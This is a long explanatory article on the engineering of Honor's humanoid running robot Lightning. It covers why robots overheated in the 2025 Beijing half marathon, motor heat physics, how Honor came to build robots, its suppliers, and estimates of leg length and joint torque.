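# The engineering of Lightning, Honor's half-marathon-winning humanoid robot

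## The 2025 robot half marathon and why robots overheated

Lightning is a 169 cm tall humanoid robot that the Chinese smartphone maker Honor built for running. On 19 April 2026 it won the robot race at the Beijing E-Town half marathon in an official time of 50 minutes 26 seconds, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Who is Winner?* (2026). Smithsonian Magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026) reports that the robot steered itself over the course and beat the human world record by several minutes.

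A year before Lightning's win, the fastest robot in the same event took nearly two hours longer. Most of its rivals did not finish, partly because their joints overheated.

### The race of 19 April 2025

At the 2025 half marathon in Beijing E-Town, an economic development zone in the south of the city, humanoid robots and thousands of human runners raced over the same 21.0975 km on separate tracks. The rules in Beijing Municipal Government's *World's First Humanoid Robot Half Marathon to Be Held in Beijing E-Town* (2025) required a humanoid appearance and two working legs, and barred wheels. Engineers could steer the robots by remote control, change their batteries, or send in replacement robots with a ten-minute penalty for each swap. The organisers expected both battery changes and replacements. Beijing Municipal Government's *Insider Details of Humanoid Robot Marathon Regulations Unveiled*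 (2025) advised teams to finish with one robot and one battery, but said the power needed for speed would probably make battery changes necessary. The aid stations stocked batteries and tools.

The official count was 20 teams, while most press reports gave a figure of 21 robots. Asia Times mentions an unofficial entry, a robot made by Unitree that fell at the start, which may explain the difference.

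Six robots covered the whole distance, according to Yin Xining's (尹希宁, 2025) *机器人闯进“半马”赛道* in China Youth Daily, Asia Times, and ASME magazine's *Walking Before They Run*. Other accounts credit only one robot with finishing in time. iRunFar's *Results of the Human vs Robot Half Marathon* (2025) reports that human runners had 3 hours 10 minutes, and only the winning robot, Tiangong Ultra, beat that limit. CGTN's *New rules defined for world's 1st humanoid robot half-marathon* (2025) reports that robots had to finish within about 3 hours 30 minutes to earn a medal. The runner-up took 3 hours 37 minutes, so only Tiangong Ultra finished within either limit.

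Fortune's *China’s first robot marathon runners trip, emit smoke, fall apart* (2025), a Bloomberg report, gives a third figure of four robots finishing within an "allotted four hours". This is harder to reconcile with the published limit of three and a half hours and with Asia Times, which gives the third-placed robot a time of 4 hours 50 minutes.

| Robot | Time | Average speed (calculated) | Changes on the way |
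|---|---|---|---|
| Tiangong Ultra | 2:40:42 | 2.19 m/s | three battery changes |
| N2, from the startup Noetix | 3:37 | 1.62 m/s | at least one battery change |
| Xingzhe-2, from the Shanghai firm DroidUp | 4:50 | 1.21 m/s | none |
| Banxing, from a Shanghai firm of the same name | 5:27:19 | 1.07 m/s | five robot swaps |

These times include stops and may include penalties, so the speeds are lower bounds on how fast the robots moved. A second N2 crossed the line third, but Fortune reports that it dropped to fourth because its team had used three substitutes and collected more than an hour of penalties. At the rate in the March rules, three swaps would have added 30 minutes. The team complained that the rule had changed to its disadvantage. Wang Haonan (王昊男, 2025) confirmed in *全球首个人形机器人半程马拉松北京亦庄开跑*, for People's Daily, that Xingzhe-2 took third place.

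Tiangong Ultra came from the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, also known as X-Humanoid, which the robotics firm UBTech, the electronics maker Xiaomi and the city government set up together. It stood about 1.8 m tall and weighed about 55 kg. It navigated by following a person who ran ahead with a signalling device on his lower back. One of its engineers told Zhao (2025), in *Chinese humanoid robot completes half-marathon in 2 hours 40 minutes*, that the team changed the battery three times. The robot also fell once, which Tang Jian, X-Humanoid's chief technology officer, blamed on a battery failure. The team used the same robot for the whole race.

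Tiangong Ultra's time of 2:40:42 over 21,097.5 metres works out at about 2.2 m/s, or 7.9 km/h, which is the baseline for judging Lightning. The fastest man in the 2025 race, Woldehawariat Desta of Ethiopia, finished in 1:02:36, or 5.6 m/s. Beijing Municipal Government's *World's First Humanoid Robot Half Marathon Kicks off in Beijing* (2025) gives Tiangong Ultra a top speed of 12 km/h but a race pace of 7 to 8 km/h.

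Robots also failed that day for reasons other than heat. One named Huan Huan collapsed shortly after the start and scattered its body armour on the track. Another, modelled on the Japanese cartoon robot Gundam, lost control and hit a barrier. The impact of each step also broke parts. Jiang Zheyuan, the founder of Noetix, told Yin that one of his robots had lost the use of an ankle at about 13 km in a test race because every screw in the ankle motor's flange had snapped. His engineers added three locating pins and put the robot in children's running shoes to soften the impact. Stronger screws or softer shoes can fix that kind of failure, but heat is harder to remove because a motor produces it whenever it exerts force.

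### How an electric joint works

Most humanoid robots move each joint with an electric motor. Current flows through the motor's coils of copper wire, called windings, and turns them into electromagnets. These push against permanent magnets on a shaft, making it turn. Engineers call the turning force torque and measure it in newton-metres (N·m). One newton-metre is the torque produced by a one-newton force, roughly the weight of a small apple, at the end of a lever one metre long.

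A small motor turns fast but with little torque, whereas a leg joint needs a lot of torque at modest speed, so designers use gears to trade speed for torque. With a gear ratio of 10, the joint turns at a tenth of the motor's speed with ten times its torque, less some friction. Designers usually put the motor, gears, sensors and the electronics that control the current into a single housing, called a joint module. This keeps the leg compact, but it also packs the heat sources close together and leaves little surface for heat to escape through.

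The heat comes mainly from the windings. Copper resists the flow of current, and this resistance turns electrical power into heat at a rate equal to the current squared times the resistance:

P = I²R

The heat from a motor's electrical resistance grows with the square of the current, and torque is roughly proportional to current, so a joint that pushes twice as hard heats its motor about four times as fast. *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (Qian, Wan and colleagues, 2026) also treats torque as proportional to current in its heat model.

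*From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion* (Ségas, Opra and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of motor heating in the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot of about 16 kg. At the hip and thigh joints, the heat in watts is 0.494 times the square of the joint torque in newton-metres. A thigh joint exerting 10 N·m therefore generates about 49 watts of heat, and one exerting 20 N·m about 198 watts. The lower-leg joints have extra gearing with a ratio of about 1.92, so the motor needs only about half as much torque to produce the same torque at the joint, and 10 N·m there generates about 13 watts. However, the motor has to spin almost twice as fast to move the leg at the same rate.

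The formula doesn't depend on movement, so a motor holding a bent knee in place draws current and heats up even though it does no mechanical work. Posture therefore has a large effect on power draw. In the Go2 experiments, a controller that walked in a crouch drew 244 watts, while one that kept the legs straighter drew 142 watts at the same speed and with the same load. Motors also generate more heat as they get hotter, because the resistance of copper rises by about 0.4% per degree Celsius. For the same torque, a motor at 80 °C generates roughly a fifth more heat than one at 25 °C.

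### Why distance makes it worse

A motor warms up when heat enters it faster than heat leaves. Qian and colleagues write this for a single motor as

C · dT/dt = I²R − (T − T_air) / R_th

where T is the motor's temperature, T_air that of the surrounding air, C the heat needed to warm the motor by one degree, and R_th a measure of how badly heat escapes. At the start of a run the motor is as cool as the air, the last term is zero, and all the heat stays inside. As the motor warms, more heat leaks away. The temperature stops rising when the two flows are equal, at T_air + R_th · I²R. Neither the length of the run nor C appears in that final value. They only decide whether the motor gets there.

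A motor takes tens of minutes to reach its final temperature. Ségas and colleagues calculate that an extra 10 watts of heat in one of the Go2's motors raises its temperature by about half a degree in 20 seconds, but by roughly 20 degrees if the robot keeps going until the temperature settles. A robot can therefore sprint with a gait that would ruin its motors over an hour. In a race of two hours and forty minutes, the motors have time to approach their final temperature, so the designer has to make sure that temperature is safe.

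Han Gang, who works on motion control at X-Humanoid, makes the same distinction. He said in Global Times' *Robot's viral 'face-covering' sprint at 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games is 'spontaneous'* (2026) that half marathons demand closer attention to heat in the hip joints after long running. He also said that in shorter races, fast arm swings can heat the shoulder joints and use so much energy that a robot cannot sustain a full 400 metres. The shoulders can heat up in such a short time because, under the square law, very high torque makes up for the shorter run.

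Excess heat breaks down the insulation on a motor's windings and can weaken its magnets, so a controller monitors the temperature and, past a set threshold, reduces or cuts the current, which also reduces the torque. *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance* (2026) describes this protection as a disturbance to the robot's movement, and warns that sustained overheating may damage the hardware. An industrial arm bolted to the floor can work more slowly, but a legged robot needs torque to stay upright. A leg that loses power in mid-stride may give way, and a robot that overheats usually stops.

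The Go2 shuts down when any one of its twelve motors passes about 86 °C. Carrying 5 kg at 1 m/s with a conventionally trained controller, it walked for 19 minutes and covered 1.1 km before it shut down. Ségas and colleagues then trained a controller with a penalty on the highest motor temperature its gait would eventually produce. With this controller, the same model of robot carried the same load for 174 minutes and 10 km, until the battery was empty. Qian and colleagues had a similar result with an older robot, the Unitree A1, carrying 3 kg. Its front-left knee motor overheated and ended the walk within 7 minutes, while a controller that took temperature into account kept the robot walking for more than 26 minutes.

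Those robots were walking on four legs, so the minutes do not apply to a running humanoid. If anything, a humanoid has the harder task, because one leg takes the whole load at each step. *Development of Integrated Liquid Cooling Joint Actuators for Humaniod Robot Applications*, by AMDT Lab, a motor research group in Guangzhou, states that heat in the joint modules "severely restricts" long and heavy work by humanoid robots.

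The 2025 results are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it. Xingzhe-2 was the only robot to finish without changing its battery. It weighed 30 kg and averaged little more than a human walking pace. Low weight and low speed reduce the torque in the joints, which reduces heat and battery drain.

### Cooling in 2025

X-Humanoid had prepared for heat before the race. Tang told Asia Times that over seven or eight months his team had made the robot lighter, improved how it shed heat, added cushioning and lengthened its legs. TechNode's *Beijing hosts world's first half marathon for humanoid robots* (2025) mentions an air-cooling system. Xiong Youjun, who led the team, told Yin that they aimed for thermal balance in the joints, so they simulated heat flow through the whole robot and designed the joints to conduct heat away. This lowered R_th in the equation above, so that the temperature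 would level off before it reached the limit. The company published no joint temperatures with these descriptions, so the main evidence that the system worked is that the robot finished the race.

Other teams improvised cooling at the roadside. A photograph by Ji Chunhong (季春红, 2025), in *“钢铁跑手”如何挑战“体能极限”*, shows engineers spraying coolant on the Banxing robot during the race. According to the caption, they also switched it from running forwards to running backwards to even out the load. Running backwards changes how much torque each joint has to supply, so it can relieve the hottest motors by making cooler ones work harder. This helps because the hottest motor determines when the robot has to stop. Asia Times reports that several other teams sprayed their robots with water.

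Liquid sprayed on a joint absorbs heat from the housing and removes more as it evaporates, but the heat starts in the windings and must first pass through the rest of the motor. The effect also fades as the surface dries, so someone has to keep up with the robot and spray it again. A more drastic remedy was to replace the robot with a substitute, which started with cold motors and a full battery. Banxing's team used five substitutes.

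The most conspicuous sign of heat that day was smoke pouring from the head of Little Giant, a 75 cm robot built by students at a Beijing college. The robot paused. Asia Times attributed this to overheating, but neither it nor Fortune identified the part that failed, and smoke from the head suggests the electronics at least as much as a leg motor. Little Giant was moving at about 0.6 m/s, and its team had planned to cover only the first three miles.

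A year later, Lightning carried its own liquid cooling system, a closed circuit that drew heat from the leg motors. Ségas and colleagues point out that such a system adds weight, consumes power and costs money, and a running robot has to carry the extra weight for the full 21 km.

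## How Honor, a smartphone maker, came to build a running robot

Honor is a consumer electronics company in Shenzhen that makes phones, tablets, laptops and watches. It belonged to the telecommunications group Huawei until 2020. Ma Guangyu (马广宇, 2026), in *荣耀找一个新身份*, an article for the technology site Leiphone, reports that Honor kept some of its researchers, sales channels and suppliers after the split, but lost Huawei's Kirin chips, HarmonyOS software and brand. In the first year after the split, Honor's share of the Chinese phone market fell as low as 3%. It recovered by selling to people who could no longer get a Huawei phone, but its share fell from about 15% to about 9% within months when Huawei returned to the high-end market in 2023.

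Honor did better abroad. 环球网, a Chinese news site, reports that its overseas market grew by almost 50% in 2025 and brought in more than half of its revenue for the first time. But Ma writes that cheap phones accounted for most of the extra sales and that Honor has since cut back its spending overseas. Ma thinks Honor turned to robots partly because it needed a bigger story for investors than phones could provide.

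### The Alpha Plan

Honor announced its new strategy, the Alpha Plan, on 2 March 2025 in Barcelona, just before MWC, the mobile industry's main trade show. The press release (Honor, 2025) describes a change "from a smartphone maker to a global leading AI device ecosystem company" in three steps. Honor would first develop an "intelligent phone" with AI agents, then work with other companies on AI for many kinds of device in what it called the "physical AI era". The third step, for an era of artificial general intelligence, is vaguer. James Li (Li Jian), the chief executive, spoke of "the co-existence between carbon-based life and silicon-based intelligence".

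Li promised more than $10 billion over five years. The release ties this sum to the second step, the shared ecosystem of devices, and doesn't mention robots, though later reports often mention the two together. The products on show were a laptop, a tablet, a watch and earbuds, but Honor's stand also had at least one humanoid. A Xinhua photograph in China Daily's *China’s Honor developing humanoid robots in $10b AI plan* (2025) shows a demonstration there on 3 March, though the caption doesn't identify the robot's maker.

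### Honor's software on a Unitree robot

Honor announced its robotics plans on 28 May 2025, at a launch event in Shenzhen for its Honor 400 phones. According to the Bloomberg report in China Daily, Honor's new-business department had decided to go further into robotics, "including human-shaped machines". SCMP's *Smartphone maker Honor joins robotics race after pledging US$10 billion AI investment* reports that Honor would develop its own robots and work with partners.

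At the same event, Honor claimed a humanoid speed record of 4 metres per second. According to GadgetMatch's *HONOR announces entry to robotics development*, which closely follows Honor's statement, the robot came from Unitree, a Chinese startup that sells humanoid and four-legged robots, while Honor trained the control algorithm and ran it through Unitree's open software interface. Unitree had therefore already solved the mechanical problems, including the motors, gears and frame.

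The 4 m/s was a peak speed, and Honor's statement, as these outlets report it, includes neither the distance nor the name of anyone who checked the measurement. Lightning's winning time eleven months later works out to an average of 6.97 m/s over the half marathon, about 1.7 times the Unitree robot's peak. The experiment gave Honor practice in making a humanoid run before it had one of its own, but a controller trained for one robot has to be retrained for another with different legs and motors.

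### The department and its team

The robots came from Honor's New Industry Incubation Department, which the company set up in April 2025, the month of the first robot half marathon. According to GadgetMatch, the department works on AI agents and "embodied AI", the industry's term for AI that controls a physical body. Ma lists five laboratories in the department, for embodied intelligence, training data, safe interaction with people, powertrains, and bionic bodies. The powertrain laboratory's name suggests Honor meant to work on motors and gears as well as software.

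Honor's job advertisements also suggest this. *2025年荣耀实习生“逐梦计划”全球启动* (2025), a call for interns, offers places in Shanghai for designers of integrated joints and for engineers to simulate joint motors, alongside posts in motion control and navigation. A later recruiting notice lists 17 kinds of robotics job, including motor drive algorithms, joint design, system testing and reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and error, usually in simulation. A phone company would not normally have deep expertise in these areas.

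Still, the core of the team came from inside Honor, a person close to the project told Ma. By the time of the race, the team had more than 200 members in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen, according to EqualOcean, a Chinese business research firm. It is unclear how many of them worked on Lightning rather than on Honor's other robots.

Ma's informant adds that the team began with humanoids but soon turned to products that Honor could mass-produce, because a large market for humanoids was too far off. One result was the Robot Phone, launched in August 2026, which has a camera on a small motorised arm that can turn to follow the user. Work on humanoids continued in parallel. Ma credits the department with winning both the half marathon and, in 2025, the overall title in a robot challenge at IROS, a large robotics conference. Both wins came before the Robot Phone went on sale.

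Reported development times for Lightning are all close to a year. EqualOcean and Caixin's *Chinese-Built Robot Wins Beijing Half-Marathon* (2026) both report that Honor formed the team about a year before the race, and Honor claims in its recruiting notice that it developed its robot technology in "less than the past year". 人民网's *11个月研发迭代、百米8.83秒打破人类纪录！拆解机器人“闪电”背后的中国智造密码* (2026), a Securities Times article carried by the People's Daily website, gives 11 months in its headline. These figures are compatible, because the race took place about twelve months after the department was founded and a little under eleven months after the announcement of 28 May 2025. The Unitree experiment took place within the longer period, so Honor probably had less than a year to design, build and test its own robot body.

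### Yuanqizai at MWC 2026

Honor's first public humanoid was a different machine from Lightning. In February 2026 环球网 reported that the company would bring a humanoid for the consumer market to that year's MWC, and that this would make Honor the first phone company in the world to enter the field. Ma points out that Xiaomi, a rival phone maker, has a humanoid called CyberOne, so the claim holds at most for humanoids aimed at consumers.

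The robot that appeared in Barcelona in March was Yuanqizai, which Honor describes in a recruiting notice as its first general-purpose humanoid. It is about 137 cm tall, compared with 169 cm for Lightning. Honor's product page lists Yuanqizai as the HONOR Robotics A1 and presents it as a steady machine for rough ground, voice conversation and dancing, whereas Lightning, the D1, is built for speed. Both robots took part in the April event, where Lightning won a prize for design and Yuanqizai won one for gait.

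Some coverage has confused the MWC robot with Lightning. Live Science's *Humanoid robots have outpaced human runners in the half-marathon* (2026) describes the MWC robot as 1.6 m tall and 80 kg, with a top speed of 4 km/h, but also credits it with running the half marathon in 48 minutes 19 seconds, which requires an average of 26 km/h. A remote-controlled Lightning set that time.

### Who made the parts

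Honor makes broad claims about how much of the work it did itself. In its recruiting notice, it describes its work as "full-stack self-development", from motors and mechanical structure to the software for motion control and perception. An engineer on the team told Yicai that Honor had independently developed Lightning's joint module (*Honor's Robot Smashes Human Record at World's Second Half-Marathon for Androids*, 2026). Li, the chief executive, made the broadest claim, saying in a remark quoted by Ma that the team makes the hardware body and writes the AI brain itself.

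After the race, phone suppliers began to publicise their part in it. Lens Technology, which started in phone glass, provided 132 types of metal structural part for the head, arms, hips and legs of Honor's robots, according to Gasgoo's *HONOR Robots Win Half-Marathon, Supply Chain "Steps Into the Spotlight"*. Lingyi iTech (领益智造), which makes precision parts for phones, told CNMRA that it supplied surface treatments and 159 core structural components for Lightning, and that its Dongguan factory had delivered the components in batches. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Suppliers pivot from smartphones to humanoid robots* also lists AAC Technologies, another phone supplier, but doesn't specify its parts. Gasgoo also includes Hesai, which makes lidar sensors that measure distance with laser light.

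| Part of Lightning | Company | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Joint modules, including motors | Honor | Honor's engineer, in Yicai |
| Motion control software | Honor | Honor's recruiting notice |
| 132 types of metal structural part | Lens Technology | Gasgoo |
| 159 structural components, surface treatment | Lingyi iTech | Lingyi's statement, in CNMRA |
| Other structural parts | AAC Technologies | Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce |
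| Lidar | Hesai | Gasgoo |
| Liquid cooling | Honor, possibly with Lens Technology | Accounts conflict |

Most of this is consistent if "self-development" means design. Phone companies routinely design a product and have other firms machine the parts, and Li's term, *ziyan* (自研), refers to research and development rather than manufacture. Yang Shuai (杨帅, 2026), in the newspaper commentary *荣耀机器人连破世界纪录，见证广东机器人产业新跃升*, sees no contradiction. Yang describes Lightning's joint modules as fully self-developed and, a paragraph later, credits precision manufacturers in the Pearl River Delta with both developing and mass-producing many of the robot's core parts. Li's statement that Honor makes the body itself is harder to defend, because Lens and Lingyi together made close to 300 kinds of structural part, if their lists don't overlap.

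Lens and Honor also shared some of the design work. Gasgoo describes their arrangement as "joint development, synchronous verification", and the problems they worked on included how to structure joints that move in several directions. How the two companies divided the work is not public.

The accounts of the cooling system contradict each other more directly. Live Science describes it as self-developed and also as "developed primarily in-house". 凤凰网科技's *荣耀机器人“闪电”百米8.94秒再破人类纪录，“元气仔”包揽小型组前四* (2026), about the version of Lightning that raced in August, attributes the liquid cooling to Honor and Lens jointly. The same sentence goes on to the 132 metal parts, so its writer may have mistakenly extended the "joint development" of the structure to the cooling. Or Lens may have contributed to the cooling for the rebuilt robot but not for the April one.

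Honor is the only source for who made the motors and gears, which matter most to a running robot. Lingyi could in principle have made them. Its annual report, 领益智造's *2025 年年度报告* (2026), offers robot makers motors, gear reducers, complete joint modules, cooling modules and even the manufacture of whole robots. But Lingyi's next half-year report mentioned only core structural parts and surface treatment in its work on Lightning, according to 证券时报's *AI终端入口正被重新定义*. Since Lingyi was trying to sell joint modules, it would have had good reason to advertise any it had supplied for the winning robot, unless its contract forbade it. Honor's claim to the joint modules is therefore plausible, though no outside engineer has published a teardown that would settle the question.

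The "full-stack" claim is least convincing for the AI that understands language. An Honor employee told Ma that the company's AI staff of more than 1,000 rely heavily on outside models and mostly build products on top of them. Honor also announced a partnership with Alibaba's Qwen models when it launched the Robot Phone. A robot doesn't need a language model to run a race, but Honor's use of outside models is relevant to Li's broader claim that the company writes its own AI brain.

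### What carried over from phones

Wang Ai, Honor's chief strategist for embodied intelligence, attributes the robot's results to ten years of experience in the phone supply chain, a period that must include several years inside Huawei. In *荣耀“闪电”连破五项世界纪录 马斯克转发关注*, Zeng Haicheng (曾海城, 2026) reports that Wang considers the key abilities to be precision manufacturing, control of the supply chain, and an understanding of power management, thermal design and precision structural parts. Wang adds that applying these abilities to robots took systematic re-engineering rather than simple "copy and paste". This caveat matters because the loads in a robot's leg are far outside anything a phone designer deals with.

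Precision parts are the clearest case of a direct transfer from phones to robots. Honor's folding phones need small, strong hinges that fit in very little space. The Magic V5, launched in July 2025, is 4.1 mm thick when open (Gordon, 2025, *‘Massive’ investment in R&D leads China’s Honor to launch world’s thinnest foldable*). Suppliers make such parts by computer-controlled machining, or by moulding a mixture of metal powder and binder, then heating it until the metal fuses. 证券时报 reports that Lingyi now uses both processes for humanoid joint modules. The phone industry can make small, complicated metal parts accurately and repeatedly, but it has much less experience with parts that must survive a running robot's full weight landing on them thousands of times, the kind of loading that disabled the Noetix robot's ankle in testing.

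Phone engineers know how to simulate heat flow and carry heat away from a crowded interior, and the same methods apply to robots. But robots produce far more heat. A phone gives off a few watts, while a single hard-working thigh motor in the four-legged Go2 gives off almost 200, so a robot needs much larger pumps, pipes and radiators. T3's *Honor used phone tech to build a record-breaking robot* (2026) cites a Reuters interview in which Du Xiaodi of Honor's robot team said Lightning used the same sort of cooling as the company's phones.

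A phone maker also knows how to charge lithium cells quickly, monitor them and cut the current before they overheat. A running robot needs all of this, but its battery has to supply many motors whose demand for power rises and falls with every stride.

Honor's testing habits probably helped too. Phone companies open and close hinges and drop handsets many thousands of times before a launch, and Honor seems to have taken the same approach with its robot. An automated digest that Caixin publishes with its article gives a total of 40,000 tests over 3,000 km. That averages only 75 m per test, so most of the tests must have been short runs or trials in which the robot covered no ground. Many short tests are good for finding weak parts and bad control settings, but they are less useful for checking heat over a whole race. The digest doesn't give the number of full-distance runs.

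Honor's suppliers did much to speed up the project. Yang writes that robot companies in Guangdong can have parts prototyped and produced nearby, which greatly shortens each round of redesign. 证券时报 makes the same case for production lines that developed alongside the phone industry's short product cycles. Honor had less than a year, so quick delivery of new parts would have let it revise the design more times. But the suppliers can't fully explain the project's speed, because they also work for Honor's competitors. By mid-2026, Lingyi had assembled several thousand sets of hardware and complete robots for a number of leading robotics companies.

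Honor's skill at mass production was less relevant to Lightning. According to Zeng, a production line at Honor's factory in Shenzhen's Pingshan district is more than 85% automated and makes a phone every 28.5 seconds. Such a line depends on a fixed design, but a racing team keeps modifying its few robots. The factory would matter if Honor began selling humanoids in large numbers.

Powerful joint motors and the control of a running body have no counterpart in a phone. Honor first practised running control on a Unitree robot, and it advertised for specialists in both fields. The robot project has since contributed technology to a phone in turn. Ma reports that the tiny motors, gear reducers and motion control algorithms in the Robot Phone's camera arm came directly from the project.

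Shang Yangxing, chief executive of the Chinese company BridgeDP Robotics, attributes the win to hardware engineering and investment rather than to any breakthrough, according to Caixin's digest. Shang thinks the harder task is generalisation, meaning robots that can cope with many different environments. BridgeDP develops motion systems and sells them to large companies entering robotics, so Shang has a commercial interest in stressing what good hardware can't do. Still, the known facts mostly support Shang's explanation of the win. Structural parts from experienced suppliers, liquid cooling and thousands of tests are established engineering, and a team of 200 is expensive. Live Science reports that Honor robots also came second and third, in around 51 and 53 minutes, which suggests a design that the company could reproduce rather than one exceptional machine.

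Honor has published no budget for the robots, so how much it invested is unknown. Shang's and Wang's accounts overlap, since Wang's "systematic re-engineering" is hardware engineering, but they disagree about whether a phone company has a special advantage in it. Kang Yu, an executive at Shoucheng Holdings who also spoke to Caixin, takes a position between theirs. Kang thinks the barriers to making robot hardware are low enough that large technology companies were bound to enter, and agrees that Honor's supply chain gives it an edge, but sees the real difficulty in motion control and the software of large AI models.

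## Legs and joints

The version of Lightning that won in April 2026 was 169 cm tall, with an effective leg length of 0.95 m and joint modules with a peak torque of 400 N·m. These figures come from Honor, and reports such as The Next Web's *A humanoid robot just beat the human half-marathon world record* (2026) repeat them. Honor has disclosed little else about the body, and its product page lists no dimensions, mass, torque or number of joints.

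### Height, leg length and mass

Honor based the legs on the build of human distance runners, according to IT之家's *荣耀机器人闪电百米跑出9秒32，打破人类记录* (2026). At a government press event in July 2026, Yan Bin, Honor's chief robot architect, gave their length as 95 cm, China Youth Daily reports. Notebookcheck gives a range of 90 to 95 cm. Honor hasn't said how it measures the legs, so the difference may depend on whether the foot is included.

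Lightning's legs are 0.95 m long, which is 56% of its height. A person's hip joint is at roughly 53% of standing height, or about 0.90 m for someone as tall as Lightning (169 cm). If Honor measures leg length from the hip joint to the ground, Lightning's legs are about 5 cm longer than those of a typical person of the same height.

Zhang (2026), in *Chinese technology enterprise HONOR (荣耀) robot "Lightning" wins Yizhuang Half Marathon*, reports that Honor's team reached a leg length of 0.95 m by shifting the joints' centres of rotation, the axes that the joints turn about. A running leg's working length is the distance from the hip axis to the ground. That axis usually passes through a bulky motor housing. Mounting the housing beside or inside the pelvis, instead of below it, adds several centimetres to the working length without making the robot taller, but leaves less room in the trunk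 for the battery and electronics. Zhang doesn't specify which joints Honor moved, or how far.

Honor has published neither Lightning's mass nor its number of joints. Live Science's figures of 80 kg and 20 degrees of freedom (independent joint movements) are for the robot from the Barcelona show. Humanoid.Guide, a catalogue of robots, has a similar entry for "HONOR's first humanoid robot", marked "Not Verified". It also lists 20 degrees of freedom, 10 of them in the hands. The other 10 would be barely enough for two running legs, leaving none for the arms.

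Other humanoids of similar height suggest a plausible range for Lightning's mass. Bolt, a running robot from Zhejiang University and the Shanghai company JingShi Technology, is 175 cm tall and weighs 75 kg, according to China Daily's *World's fastest humanoid robot unveiled, given Usain Bolt namesake* (2026). The L7, a 2025 humanoid from the Chinese company 星动纪元, is 171 cm tall and weighs 65 kg, according to 环球网. Unitree's H1 is slightly taller than either and weighs about 47 kg. Lightning probably weighs between 47 and 75 kg, and the estimates below assume 60 kg.

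### Step length and step rate

A runner's speed is the length of each step multiplied by the number of steps per second:

speed = step length × step rate

Lightning averaged 6.97 m/s over the half marathon. Honor has not published its step rate, so the step length can only be estimated. At 3 steps a second, which is typical of elite human distance runners, each step would have covered about 2.3 m and the race would have taken about 9,000 steps. The step length would have been about 2.8 m at 2.5 steps a second and 1.7 m at 4 steps a second. Gao Shiming, who leads Honor's work on robot perception, puts Lightning's speed in the race at about 7 to 8 m/s, according to IT之家. That is slightly above the official average, which is consistent with the robot slowing for bends. At 8 m/s and 3 steps a second, each step would be about 2.7 m.

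A step of 2.3 m is almost two and a half times the length of the leg, which is possible because a runner spends part of each step in the air. Suppose the leg swings from 30 degrees in front of vertical to 30 degrees behind it while the foot is on the ground. The hip then moves forward by

2 × 0.95 m × sin 30° = 0.95 m

At 6.97 m/s this takes 0.136 seconds. Lightning would cover the other 1.4 m of the step in the air, in about 0.2 seconds.

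At a given running speed and swing angle, a longer leg stays on the ground longer in each step, so it doesn't have to push as hard. Gravity pulls on the robot throughout each step, which lasts a third of a second, but the leg can push back only during the 0.136 seconds of contact. Its average upward push therefore has to be about 2.4 times the robot's weight. With a 0.80 m leg, contact would last only 0.115 seconds, and the average push would have to be 2.9 times the robot's weight. The longer leg also lets the hip joint turn more slowly, at an average of 7.7 radians per second through its 60-degree sweep instead of 9.1, which affects the choice of gear ratio.

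Avik De, a robotics engineer who wrote his doctoral thesis on hopping and running robots, explains in *Honor's humanoid ran the fastest half-marathon* (2026) that the knee mainly supplies the force that stops the body's fall and sends it up again during stance, while the hip mainly swings the other leg forward for the next step. A robot runs faster by lengthening its stride, shortening its stance, or both. A shorter stance takes more torque at the knee, because the same change of momentum must happen in less time. A longer stride or a quicker swing takes more torque and power at the hip.

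Leg length is only one of several limits on speed. In August 2026 Unitree showed a humanoid nicknamed Superman that has 85 cm legs and a top speed of 12.66 m/s, according to Yicai's *Unitree's 'Superman' Robot Smashes Human Record for Standing Vertical Jump* (2026). Its legs are 10 cm shorter than Lightning's were in April, yet its top speed is 1.8 times Lightning's race average. A peak in a short run is very different from an average over 50 minutes, but Superman's speed shows that strong, fast joints can make up for shorter legs. Honor still considered longer legs worthwhile and extended Lightning's to 1.05 m for the August 2026 sprints.

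### What 400 N·m can do

An engineer on Honor's team told Yicai that Lightning's motor has a peak torque of 400 N·m. A specification summary on 凤凰网科技 gives the same figure for the joint module, which is more plausible because a motor small enough for a leg produces far less torque before gearing. Neither source specifies which joints reach 400 N·m, but the knees and hips are most likely because they do most of the leg's mechanical work.

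Briel's *HONOR D1* gives a torque of 600 N·m instead. Its figure for coolant flow, 4 litres per minute, is close to the one Honor's engineer gave, so the two accounts probably describe the same robot. The 400 N·m figure is better supported, because it comes from a member of the team and appeared again in August, while Briel cites no source for 600 N·m.

Seen from the side, the force on the body acts roughly along a straight line from the foot to the hip. When the knee bends, it moves forward of that line, and its distance from the line is the lever arm. The force with which the leg pushes against the ground is the knee's torque divided by the lever arm.

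Assume that the thigh and shin are each half of 0.95 m, or 0.475 m, and that the knee bends 40 degrees from straight. Then

lever arm = 0.475 m × sin 20° ≈ 0.16 m

force = 400 N·m ÷ 0.1625 m ≈ 2,460 N

That is about the weight of 250 kg. The result is an estimate, because Honor hasn't published the length of either segment or confirmed that the knee is one of the joints that reach 400 N·m. The calculation also ignores the weight of the leg and any help from the hip and ankle. The bend of the knee makes a large difference:

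| Knee bend | Lever arm | Force at 400 N·m |
|---|---|---|
| 20° | 0.08 m | 4,850 N |
| 40° | 0.16 m | 2,460 N |
| 60° | 0.24 m | 1,680 N |

A nearly straight leg can support a heavy load with little torque, while a deeply crouched leg needs much more. But a runner's leg needs some bend when it lands, because a completely straight leg can't bend to absorb the impact or extend further to push off.

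A robot running at Lightning's speed may need most of the 2,460 N. A 60 kg robot weighs about 590 N, and an average push of 2.4 times that is about 1,440 N. The force rises from zero at touchdown and falls back to zero at take-off, so its peak is well above its average. If it follows half a sine wave, the peak is about 2,260 N, which requires around 370 N·m at a knee bent 40 degrees. A 75 kg robot would peak at about 2,830 N and would have to keep its knee straighter. By this estimate, the stated peak torque is close to what the race required.

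A motor's heat output rises with the square of its torque, so it produces 16 times as much heat at 400 N·m as at 100 N·m, and no joint could hold 400 N·m for the whole race. Running is possible because the peaks are brief. At 3 steps a second, each foot is on the ground for about a fifth of the time. A knee that peaks at 370 N·m in every stance and rests in between produces about as much heat as one that exerts a steady 120 N·m. Swinging the leg also takes torque, which adds to the heat. Honor has not published the joints' continuous torque, the most they can sustain without overheating, which would be more informative than peak torque for a half marathon.

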